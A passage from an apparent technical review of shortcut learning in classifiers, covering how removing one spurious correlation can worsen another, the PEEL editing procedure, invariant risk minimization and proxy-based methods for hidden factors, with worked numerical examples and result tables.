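When group DRO, which trains to improve the worst-performing group, had background labels, it nearly closed the background gap, but the object gap more than doubled. Accuracy on cars with only the wrong object fell from 86.4% to 69.1%. Accuracy on cars with both the wrong object and the wrong background rose from 28.4% to 39.5%, so someone who looked only at this worst case would have seen an improvement. Li and colleagues tested four methods that use shortcut labels, giving each method labels for one factor at a time. In all eight cases, the gap for the unlabelled factor widened.

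The background gap of −60.2, the most striking figure in the table, has a second possible cause. Subsampling for the object leaves only about 800 of the 8,000 images, and a network may depend more on backgrounds simply because it has seen so few cars. Group DRO discards no images and still shows the effect. Labels for both factors helped every method, but they left subsampling with only about 80 images, which explains its accuracy of 71.1%.

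Methods that guess the labels had the same problem. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats the images it gets wrong as the ones that break the shortcut, and trains again with extra weight on them. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The images it gets wrong therefore break different shortcuts depending on when the first training stops. Stopping after one pass gave a background gap of −8.1 and an object gap of −13.3, while stopping after two gave a background gap of −23.3 and an object gap of −5.3.

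General-purpose data augmentation sometimes did worse than no augmentation. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, reduced the object gap to −4.8 but tripled the background gap to −45.0. Some other reported cases are less convincing. Each single-factor gap is measured on at most 250 test images, so sampling alone gives a standard error of about two points. Li and colleagues say one augmentation method made the background shortcut worse because its gap was −16.0 instead of −15.3, but that difference is well within the error.

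### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues used ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to test whether the effect also occurs with shortcuts that nobody planted. They noticed that many training images of cardboard boxes, in the class "carton", carry a watermark in Chinese characters, while none of the carton images in the validation set do. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a transparent watermark to every validation image. This lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Some models trained on hundreds of millions of web images were also affected, perhaps because their training data contain watermarked cartons too.

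ImageNet models can also use the background and the surface texture of objects. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy lost on such images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. It also increased the accuracy gained on carton images when a watermark is added, from 30 to 36 points, probably because the watermark remains visible, or even stands out more, after the texture has changed. But the validation set contains only 50 cartons, so the increase amounts to three images. Over all 1,000 classes, the accuracy lost because of the watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. Most of the other increases in this experiment are about as small. ImageNet-W clearly shows that the watermark is a shortcut, but UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that removing one shortcut strengthens another.

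Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble. The user must know which kinds of shortcut exist but doesn't have to label them in individual images. The method disrupts each kind with its own augmentation, such as swapping backgrounds or overlaying random characters. Training one classifier on all the augmented images can fail because the augmentations interfere with one another, as the texture example suggests. The method therefore trains a separate last layer for each augmentation, and one for unaltered images, on top of a shared network. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration an image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly.

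On UrbanCars this left gaps of −2.1 for the background, −2.7 for the object and −5.9 for both, with 96.7% accuracy on the training mix. On ImageNet it reduced the accuracy drop from the watermark to 6.2 points, and it also improved on ordinary training for texture and background. Much of the gain against the watermark comes from the augmentations, since a single last layer trained on all of them had a drop of 6.7 points. The separate layers helped more with texture and background.

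### Losing a vote

Why should the second gap widen at all? Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives an answer from a simple linear model. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that each feature of an image points to one of them. A feature is right with probability p, independently of the others once we know the class. By Bayes' rule, a feature pointing to "urban" multiplies the odds of an urban car by p / (1 − p). Multiplying odds means adding logarithms, so each feature casts a vote of size

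log(p / (1 − p)),

and the model chooses the class with the larger total. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, learns exactly these votes if it has unlimited data.

Suppose the core feature is right 80% of the time, which gives it a vote of 1.39. Two shortcuts each agree with the target in 95% of training cases, so each has a vote of 2.94. To remove a shortcut, we randomize it in the training images, so it agrees with the target half the time and its vote is log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The table shows the total vote for the correct class when the core feature is right. A negative total means a wrong answer.

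| Shortcuts that point the right way | None removed | Shortcut 1 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.28 | 4.33 | 1.39 |
| Only shortcut 1 | 1.39 | −1.56 | 1.39 |
| Only shortcut 2 | 1.39 | 4.33 | 1.39 |
| Neither | −4.50 | −1.56 | 1.39 |

In the second row, shortcut 2 is misleading, but shortcut 1 happens to cancel it, so the core feature determines the prediction and the whole group is classified correctly. Once shortcut 1 is removed, shortcut 2 outweighs the core feature and the whole group is misclassified. The vote of shortcut 2 is 2.94 in both cases, so in this model the errors come from losing the offsetting vote of shortcut 1 and not from any strengthening of shortcut 2.

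The general rule is that removing a shortcut with vote s lowers the total by s in every group where that shortcut was pointing the right way. Such a group flips to wrong if its total was positive and no larger than s. The worst group behaves differently. All the remaining shortcuts are misleading there, so its total is

core vote − sum of the remaining shortcut votes,

and every removal raises it. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as we remove more shortcuts, although it may not rise for a while. In the example it stays at zero after the first removal, even though the total has improved from −4.50 to −1.56.

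The last expression also shows that we don't always need to remove every shortcut. The model is right on every group once the core vote exceeds the sum of the remaining shortcut votes. If the core feature is right 95% of the time (a vote of 2.94) and two shortcuts are right 90% and 80% of the time (2.20 and 1.39), the shortcut votes sum to 3.59, which exceeds the core vote. Each shortcut vote alone is smaller than the core vote, so removing either shortcut is enough. In general, the smallest set of shortcuts we need to remove consists of the strongest ones.

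Removing shortcuts lowers accuracy in the hospital or street where the correlations hold. In the table's example, accuracy on data like the training data falls from 97.9% to 95% after the first removal, and to 80% after the second, when only the imperfect core feature remains.

This effect can occur even when the core feature is perfectly reliable. If every feature predicts the label without exception in the training data, gradient descent on a linear model tends towards the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. Each feature's contribution to the score is then the square of its magnitude. Alavi gives an example with a core feature of magnitude 1 and shortcuts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. When the second and third shortcuts are misleading, the total is 1 + 0.81 − 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.68, so the model still predicts the correct class. Removing the first shortcut lowers the total to −0.13,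 and the prediction becomes wrong.

### Tests with two, four and eight shortcuts

The UrbanCars results fit this account. In all eight cases with labels for one factor, accuracy fell on cars where only the other factor was wrong and rose on cars where both were wrong. Alavi rebuilt the dataset and saw the effect again. Just Train Twice narrowed the background gap from −8.3 to −1.2 but widened the object gap from −10.1 to −16.4.

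A more direct test needs shortcuts that we can remove exactly. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 95% of training images and a semi-transparent watermark does in 90%. Randomizing one or both in the training images gave these accuracies, averaged over five runs.

| Removed in training | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Worst group |
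|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

Removing either shortcut alone lowered accuracy on the group in which the other shortcut was misleading, by 3.8 points in one case and 5.7 in the other, while accuracy on the worst group improved at every step. Accuracy on the training mix fell only from 98.9% to 98.5%. The network had already learned useful features from ImageNet, so it could recognize the birds well.

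In the second, harder test, a network had to tell cats from dogs in small images. Alavi added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes to the images, each matching the animal in 95% of cases. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on the training mix and 0% in the worst group. With all four shortcuts removed, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that this network could achieve from the animals alone. The expected number of images with all four shortcuts misleading was only 0.05 in a training set of 8,000, so methods that rely on group labels had almost no such examples to learn from, and the best of them reached 43.6% in the worst group.

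Alavi then trained networks with every subset of the four shortcuts removed, and checked how each further removal changed accuracy in each group. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. In groups where the removed shortcut had favored the correct answer and another shortcut still favored a wrong one, accuracy fell by 33 points on average.

The rule wrongly predicted that removing a helpful shortcut would make no difference to groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been removed. These groups lost 8.5 points. The rule assumes that the core feature is right, but the network could not always recognize the animal. When it couldn't, the remaining shortcuts supplied the correct answer until the last one was removed.

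With eight shortcuts, removing the first four did not protect the model against the other four. In groups where at least one of the other four was misleading but none of the first four were, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. It declined significantly in 11 of these 15 groups and improved in none. Removing all eight shortcuts brought accuracy in the worst group to 68.6%.

These results depend on editing every training image. When Alavi simulated the linear model with only half of the examples edited, the model still relied partly on the "removed" shortcut, and only 35% of the predicted declines occurred. This may be one reason milder corrections do not always produce the effect.

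### When the weight itself grows

In the logistic model, the second shortcut's weight stays the same because unlimited data determine it. With fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the model learns. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear regression in which training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

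Suppose that three core features determine the target, y = 2z1 + 2z2 + 2z3, and that there are two shortcuts,

s1 = z1 − 3z2 and s2 = z1 − 3z3.

The only training example has z1 = 1 and z2 = z3 = 0, so both shortcuts equal 1 and the target is 2. Any weights on z1, s1 and s2 that add up to 2 fit this example, and their sum of squares is smallest when each is 2/3. If we delete s2, the weights on z1 and s1 have to make up its contribution, so with the smallest sum of squares each rises from 2/3 to 1.

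The deletion affects groups differently. Through s1, the model in effect multiplies z2 by −2 before the deletion and by −3 after it. The correct multiplier is 2, so predictions get worse for cases that differ mainly in z2. The multiplier for z3 improves from −2 to 0.

Removing a shortcut can hurt some groups even when there is no second shortcut. Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with and without a label for earrings as an extra input. Removing the label lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%. However, accuracy rose from 33% to 59% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and fell from 95% to 84% for people with both. On a collection of online comments, hiding identity terms lowered accuracy by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word "gay" and raised it by 19 points on harmless comments containing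 the word.

They also prove that even if balancing makes the shortcut and target independent in both the training and the test data, deleting the shortcut can raise or lower the error, depending on how the core features vary. The earlier argument for balancing assumed enough data to learn the best predictor, which this setting lacks. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew.

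Their evidence that a second shortcut becomes stronger in a real network is modest. They gave the lipstick model labels for hair colour and earrings, then removed the hair-colour label. To measure reliance on earrings, they set each person's earring label to whichever value was worse for the model's prediction. This lowered accuracy by 15.4 points with the hair-colour label and by 16.8 points without it. Accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick fell from 37% to 33% when the hair-colour label was removed.

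Training on unlabelled photographs can recover some of the lost accuracy. The model with the earring label predicts the answers for 50,000 of them, and a model without the label then learns from these predictions and the original data. This second model reached 83.2% accuracy overall and 58.7% for people with earrings and no lipstick, keeping most of the gain for that group.

### Removing shortcuts by editing images

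If removing only some shortcuts is risky for some groups, we need a way to find and remove the rest. Alavi proposes a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). It needs edits to an image that should not change the correct answer, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark, but it doesn't need group labels.

PEEL starts with an ordinary trained model and a list of candidate edits. It applies each edit to held-out images, and an automatic validator rejects results that seem to have altered the object. PEEL then measures how much each edit changes the model's score, compared with harmless edits such as mirroring the image. An edit with a clearly larger effect has probably exposed a shortcut. An auditor inspects 50 accepted examples of each such edit and discards the edit if too many could be bad. With no bad examples among 50, we can be 95% confident that fewer than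 5.8% are bad. Finally, PEEL retrains the model on images with the approved edits applied at random and repeats the process until no candidate stands out.

PEEL uses the model's scores because altering a shortcut may not change its prediction. In the eight-shortcut experiment, altering a single shortcut almost never changed the answer, because the other seven together still had more influence than the animal. A version of PEEL that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. The version based on scores found all eight in every run, and its models reached 71.2% accuracy in the worst group.

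Some edits change the correct label. Suppose training randomizes the background but not the watermark, and an editor pastes a landbird over a waterbird without changing the label "waterbird" or the watermark typical of waterbirds. A model can fit this example only by relying more on the watermark than on the bird, and it will then misclassify landbirds with the same watermark.

If a share δ of accepted edits is bad in this way, a core feature with reliability p is right in training with probability p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. In the logistic model all groups remain correct as long as

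δ < (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where R is the sum of the remaining shortcut votes and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) converts it back to a probability. Take again the core feature at 95% and shortcuts at 90% and 80%. If we remove only the weaker shortcut, the model tolerates 5.6% bad edits. Removing only the stronger one raises the limit to 16.7%, and removing both raises it to 50%.

Models that fit noise-free data perfectly have no such margin. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this, which is why PEEL does not keep training until every example fits.

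When Alavi randomized only the background in the Waterbirds images with two shortcuts and made 5% of the edits bad, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The theory put the limit on bad edits at 10% with the background removed and 50% with both shortcuts removed, but performance collapsed much earlier. The formula had ignored that only 21% of the birds are waterbirds. A corrected version gives limits of 3% and 21%, which agree with the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing them. In the cat and dog networks, accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp limit.

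On Waterbirds, PEEL reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy with the audit and 85.6% without it. Its list of edits included swapping the bird as a deliberate trap, and this edit changed the model's score as much as a real shortcut would. The auditor judged all 50 examples of the edit to be bad and removed it from the list.

### The audited certificate

PEEL also produces an upper bound on the error of the finished model. Apart from allowances for sampling error, it is

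held-out error + max over edit types of [share of edits that change the prediction / (1 − b)],

where b is the audit's upper bound on the share of bad edits of that type. The argument is short. If an edit leaves the correct answer the same, the model can be wrong on the edited image only if it was wrong on the original or if its prediction changed. Bad edits might hide some of these changes by diluting the good ones, and dividing by 1 − b allows for that. The images and the audit must be new ones that PEEL did not use for training or for choosing edits.

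In the tests that met its assumptions, the bound always held, though it was loose. For the two-shortcut Waterbirds model, the bound was about 8 to 9%, while the measured error was below 2%.

The certificate covers only mixtures of single edits, so it leaves out images in which several edits act at once. These include the groups that matter most in this section, where several shortcuts mislead together. In a simulation with two shortcuts, reversing one changed 24% of predictions and reversing the other changed 19.5%, but reversing both made every answer wrong. The certificate also leaves out any shortcut for which nobody proposed an edit. Its bound assumes that the validator does not favour some images over others. When a simulated validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed a prediction, the bound failed in 98% of trials.

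### Generated edits

The edits so far were exact because Alavi composed the images from separate layers. For ordinary photographs, someone has to think of the edits and then make them. An extended version of PEEL compares images that the model classifies wrongly or with low confidence to images it classifies with high confidence. One AI model captions both sets, a language model turns the differences into guesses such as "a forest background", and an image generator makes the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a collection of dog pictures in which location correlates with breed, and it has an easier and a harder version.

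| Data | Ordinary training | Best method with group labels | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two shortcuts | 66.5 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 78.9 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 92.2 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 44.8 | 89.9 | – | 42.8 |
| Spawrious, easier | 55.1 | 80.1 | – | 73.2 |
| Spawrious, harder | 34.1 | 44.1 | – | 46.5 |

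The exact edits outperformed the methods that use group labels, but they also contain more information than the labels. The language model only had to choose among the operations that had produced the datasets. With generated edits, the procedure outperformed ordinary training in five of six cases and the group-label methods in one.

The edits more often failed to remove the shortcut than damaged the object, which the generator altered in at most 0.3% of the edited training images that Alavi could check. On the bird and car images, only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true type of background, and the generator could not reliably add or remove watermarks. On CelebA, the shortcut is the person's gender, which is hard to edit without affecting the hair. In two of the three runs, the audit rejected every proposed edit, leaving the original model.

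### How do the methods compare?

UrbanCars is the only dataset on which both studies report all three gaps.

| Method | Tested by | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Li and colleagues | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Refitted last layer, labels for both | Li and colleagues | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | Li and colleagues | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |
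| Ordinary training | Alavi | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| Refitted last layer, labels for both | Alavi | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | Alavi | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| PEEL, exact edits | Alavi | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| PEEL, generated edits (one set) | Alavi | −12.1 | −2.8 | −22.6 |

PEEL with exact edits has the smallest gaps, but Alavi did not run Last Layer Ensemble, and the two studies started from different baselines. The set-up can greatly affect a method's results. With both shortcuts wrong, the refitting method's gap was −45.2 in one study and −3.6 in the other, a larger difference than that between most of the methods. Alavi refitted the last layer on validation images, where backgrounds and objects are balanced, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the studies.

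Last Layer Ensemble and PEEL with exact edits both depend on swapping the background and the object cleanly. ShortcutProbe also retrains only the last layer, but it needs only held-out images with their class labels, not edits or group labels. It did better than generated edits on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA. On Spawrious, where the held-out images had the same correlations as the training data, it did not improve on ordinary training.

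In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to reduce reliance on shortcuts without knowing what the shortcuts are. Their method applies to transformers, networks that assign an attention weight to each word or image patch. They first train one copy of the network with a loss that penalizes confident mistakes, because models that rely on shortcuts are often overconfident. A second copy learns to match the first copy's predictions and attention weights while random masking hides 10 to 20% of the positions. The masking is meant to stop the network from depending on one fixed region, such as a watermark.

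Zhao and colleagues tested MiMu on a nine-class subset of ImageNet with added watermarks. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% on images with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. No gap widened, but the gains are much smaller than those from exact edits on other datasets. They compared MiMu with general augmentation and with methods that guess shortcut labels, but did not test it on UrbanCars or compare it directly with Last Layer Ensemble or PEEL.

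For text, the closest common test is HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. MiMu raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.7%, slightly ahead of three methods that used prior knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut. In Alavi's experiments with the same type of language model, training on rewritten sentences raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Using PEEL to choose the rewrites was no better than using all twelve kinds.

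On a second text task, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, MiMu shifted errors from one class to the other. In a test set where nearly all pairs share most of their words, its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on duplicates. Reweighting the training examples using knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut raised both accuracies, to 50.6% and 89.2% respectively.

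## What can be guaranteed about factors that nobody recorded?

MiMu and Just Train Twice work without labels for the shortcuts, so they need another way to tell shortcuts from core features. The training data alone cannot provide one. Suppose a hospital has only X-rays and diagnoses, and half its patients have pneumonia. Two yes-or-no features of the images predict the disease, a cloudy patch and a letter in the corner. Each agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of patients, and among patients with the same diagnosis the two are independent. We know that the patch is the core feature, but an algorithm cannot learn this from the data because the two features play identical roles in it.

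Two causal explanations fit these data equally well. Either the patch has the same relation to pneumonia in every hospital and the letter's correlation is local, or the reverse. Now consider a new hospital where the shortcut's correlation is reversed, so that it agrees with the diagnosis in only 10% of patients. When patch and letter agree there, either answer is right half the time. When they disagree, let the model follow the patch in a share q of cases. Its accuracy is then

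0.1 + 0.8q if the patch is the core feature, and 0.9 − 0.8q if the letter is.

The two accuracies add up to 100%, so no model is guaranteed to beat the 50% we would get by guessing. More X-rays from the first hospital would not help, because both explanations predict exactly the same data.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with handwritten digits, whose shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases and whose colour agrees in 85%. The data are an equal mixture from two environments. In one version, shape is the core feature, and colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other version, colour is the core feature, and shape agrees in 80% and 70%. Merging the environments gives both versions the same distribution. More generally, Lin and colleagues prove that whenever shortcuts are related to the target, some other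 process generates exactly the same inputs and targets but has at least one of those shortcuts among its stable features.

### What several environments add

If we record which environment each digit came from, we can tell the two versions apart. In the version where shape is the core feature, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, and only colour's rate of agreement changes.

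Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a statistical procedure on this idea. They assume that some set S of the recorded variables determines the target in the same way everywhere:

Y = g(X_S, ε), where the noise ε is independent of X_S and has the same distribution in every environment.

The direct causes of the target have a stable relation to it across environments if no environment interferes with the target itself and, in the main results, no hidden variable influences it. The other variables may change freely. The procedure tests every subset of variables for a stable relation to the target and reports only the variables shared by every subset that passes. For a doctor's verdict on a skin lesion, if border and size pass together, and border and colour also pass together, the procedure reports at most the border. With high probability,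 every variable it reports is a direct cause, but it may report nothing when the environments hardly differ, because nearly every subset then passes.

This procedure needs meaningful variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each one, so it cannot work directly on pixels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, learns a representation Φ instead. It requires a single final classifier w to be the best one for that representation in every training environment:

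minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimizing R_e(w ∘ Φ) for every environment e.

For the usual losses, this means that the average target at a given value of Φ(X) is the same in all environments. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause X1, a target Y = X1 + noise and an effect X2 = Y + noise. X1 and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the noise in X2 has variance 1 in both. A regression on X1 alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Adding X2 improves the predictions in both, but the coefficient of X2 is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so IRM rejects the combination.

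The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version uses a penalty:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ(X) is the prediction itself and w is a number that multiplies it. If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty applies.

IRM can also suit the X-ray task, even though the disease causes the core features. If pneumonia is equally common in all hospitals, a cloudy patch indicates the same probability of disease in each. But if pneumonia is more common in one hospital, even the core features violate IRM's constraint. Like the constraints in CACM, this constraint can also hold in all the training environments and fail in a new one.

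### How many environments are enough?

Two environments can be enough when there is one shortcut, but with several, a combination of them may look stable even though each one changes. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out when this happens. In their model the target is 1 or −1, and neither its frequencies nor its relation to the core features changes between environments. The d shortcut dimensions are normally distributed in environment e, with mean μ_e when the target is 1 and −μ_e when it is −1, and each has variance σ_e². The input is a linear mixture of all these features, and they can be recovered from it. With unlimited data from each environment, there is no sampling error.

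Suppose we combine the shortcuts into one number, using a list of weights p of length 1. The best coefficient for this number in environment e is 2(p · μ_e)/σ_e². For IRM to accept the combination, the coefficient must be the same everywhere:

p · μ_e = c · σ_e² for every training environment e.

Each environment adds one equation, and there are d weights to choose. A solution exists if there are at most d environments and their means are linearly independent. The resulting predictor satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so it does better on IRM's objective. With more than d environments, only predictors without shortcuts satisfy the constraint, apart from exceptional cases.

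For example, let the shortcuts be the scanner's noise pattern and the letter, each with variance 1. In hospital A their means are 3 and 1 for sick patients, and −3 and −1 for healthy ones. In hospital B they are 1 and 3 for sick patients, and −1 and −3 for healthy ones. Neither shortcut is stable, but their sum has a mean of 4 among the sick in both hospitals, so IRM accepts it. In a new hospital with both correlations reversed, that mean would be −4, and the sum would point to the wrong diagnosis. If a third training hospital had means of 3 and 2 for sick patients, IRM would reject the sum and every other combination of the two shortcuts.

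Arjovsky and colleagues had given a larger number of environments as sufficient for linear models, roughly d_x − r + d_x/r, where d_x is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation. For a 128 × 128 colour image and a rank of 10, this is about 54,000 environments. The number in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem depends only on how many shortcut dimensions there are, but an image can easily have more of these than a study has hospitals.

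When the input is a nonlinear mixture, even this count gives no protection. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the shortcuts on nearly all the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut dimensions grows. In a test environment far from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary model, and if the correlations are reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. The construction proves that the objective allows such a predictor but leaves open whether training would find it. IRM worked reasonably well on the coloured digits, which have one shortcut.

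### Guessing the environments from a model's errors

If the data has no environment labels, one can try to infer them. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) trains an ordinary model, uses its predictions to divide the data into environments, and then applies invariant learning to those environments. Learning from Failure gives extra weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. Both methods rely on the initial model using mainly shortcuts. Lin and colleagues tested them on the two versions of the digits, where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of test cases. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

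| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Colour is the easier feature to learn in both versions. EIIL discards it, which helps when colour is the shortcut but ruins a good model when colour is the core feature.

Lin and colleagues simulate a shortcut whose strength changes over time, and they can vary how reliable each feature is. The table shows the lowest accuracy across four test environments.

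| Average agreement of the shortcut | Agreement of the core feature | Ordinary training | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.3 | 16.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| 85% | 80% | 25.8 | 49.2 |
| 95% | 80% | 7.6 | 59.4 |

EIIL helped a great deal when the shortcut was stronger than the core feature, made little difference when they were equally strong, and did serious harm when the core feature was stronger, but in practice nobody knows which is stronger.

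The same reasoning explains why these methods tend to find the strongest shortcut first. Suppose sex and scanner type each agree with the diagnosis in 95% of patients, independently within each diagnosis, and the initial network relies only on sex. It then misclassifies exactly the patients whose sex suggests the wrong diagnosis. Scanner type still agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of those patients, so it remains as good a shortcut as before, however much extra weight they get. Finding it would require repeating the procedure, and at some point the strongest remaining feature will be the core feature.

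Alavi proves a related result for edited images. In the linear voting model, randomizing a shortcut changes the score by twice the shortcut's vote half the time and has no effect otherwise. Searching for the edit with the largest effect therefore removes shortcuts one by one, starting with the strongest. Requiring edits to leave the correct answer unchanged gives this search some protection against removing the core feature.

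Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, infers environments from extra recorded information Z, such as each observation's time or place. It searches for the division of the data by Z under which the current representation looks least stable, and trains the representation to remain stable under every such division. They prove that two conditions are sufficient for this to work and, under some further assumptions, necessary. Z must add no information about the target once the core features are known, and for every shortcut, there must be some division by Z across which the shortcut's relation to the target changes. Time often meets the first condition, but a direct cause or effect of the target does not.

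In the simulation, ZIN used time and scored 85.4% in the case where EIIL fell to 16.8%. On CelebA photographs, Lin and colleagues predicted whether a person was smiling, with gender as an unrecorded shortcut. Ordinary training reached 47.6% in the worst test environment. ZIN also reached 47.6% with one other attribute as Z, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which a smile may well affect, so the first condition is doubtful there.

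### Proxies for a hidden factor

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden factor. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, give the example of a patient's home region as a proxy for income. They allow the hidden factor U to influence both the image and the target. The best prediction for a given image then differs between hospitals, so they look for the best predictor for one new hospital instead of equal risk everywhere. They assume that only the frequencies of U's values change between hospitals, and that everything else stays the same within each subgroup of patients who share a value of U.

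The simplest case is a factor that the old hospital recorded for training but that is unavailable when the model is in use, as often happens with sensitive attributes. If P is the old hospital and Q the new one, then

Q(Y | x) ∝ Σ_u P(Y | x, u) · P(u | x) · Q(u) / P(u).

The training data provide everything except Q(u), which we can estimate from unlabelled images. Suppose U is smoking and a classifier flags 90% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers in the old hospital. If it flags 55% of patients in the new one, the share s of smokers there satisfies 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.55, so s is 50%.

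If nobody recorded U at all, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need two further variables from the old hospital: a proxy W that depends only on U, and a concept C, such as a physician's summary, that accounts for the whole relation between image and target within each subgroup. They fix one value c of the concept and make a table A of how often each category of image occurs with each category of the proxy. A second table, B, counts only the patients with a given target value y. Both tables are sums of layers, one per subgroup, and each subgroup's layer in B is its layer in A multiplied by P(y | c, u). These multipliers are the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B, and its eigenvectors show how the proxy is distributed in each subgroup. The method doesn't label the subgroups, but the formula above sums over them, so the labels don't matter.

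This works only if the image and the proxy each have at least as many categories as U, the multipliers differ between subgroups, and certain matrices are invertible. Every subgroup in the new hospital must also occur in the old one, which is the overlap condition applied to an unobserved factor.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid reconstructing the subgroups. With several training hospitals they need no concept either. For each image x they look for a bridge function M that satisfies

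E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w M(w, x) · P_r(w | x) in every training hospital r.

Suppose that, among patients with a certain kind of image, 30% have w = 1 in hospital A and 60% in hospital B, and that the pneumonia rate among all these patients is 32% in A and 44% in B. The two equations give M = 0.2 for w = 0 and M = 0.6 for w = 1. If 80% of such patients in a new hospital have w = 1, their predicted pneumonia rate is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%, which we can calculate without knowing what U is.

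There must be at least as many training hospitals as U has values, and at least as many proxy categories. For a yes-or-no factor, two hospitals can be enough, however many features of the image the factor affects. This is far fewer than IRM needs, but the method also requires a good proxy, and images and proxy values from the new hospital. If U is continuous, no finite number of hospitals is enough in general, but Tsai and colleagues expect that if the relations are smooth, the error will shrink as hospitals are added.

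Tsai and colleagues tried both approaches in a small experiment on chest X-rays, predicting whether the radiologist's report contained no finding. Sex was the shortcut, age the proxy and the report the concept. The version with concepts recovered much of the accuracy lost under the shift, but it used reports from the new hospital, which are also the source of the target labels. The version with two training hospitals was barely better than pooling their data. They suggest that the hospitals were too few or too similar. Age is also a questionable proxy. The theory requires the image and the proxy to be related only through U, but neural networks can predict age directly from an X-ray.

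A single proxy can be enough under another assumption. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) assumes that for each value of the hidden factor, some input reveals it with probability at least η, where η > 1/2. The method then recovers P(u | x) up to an error proportional to (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is about 0.01 for η = 0.99 but 2 for η = 0.6. It needs no proxy values from the new hospital. It suits images better than short lists of variables, because an image is more likely to reveal the hidden factor.

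### Several hidden factors and few proxies

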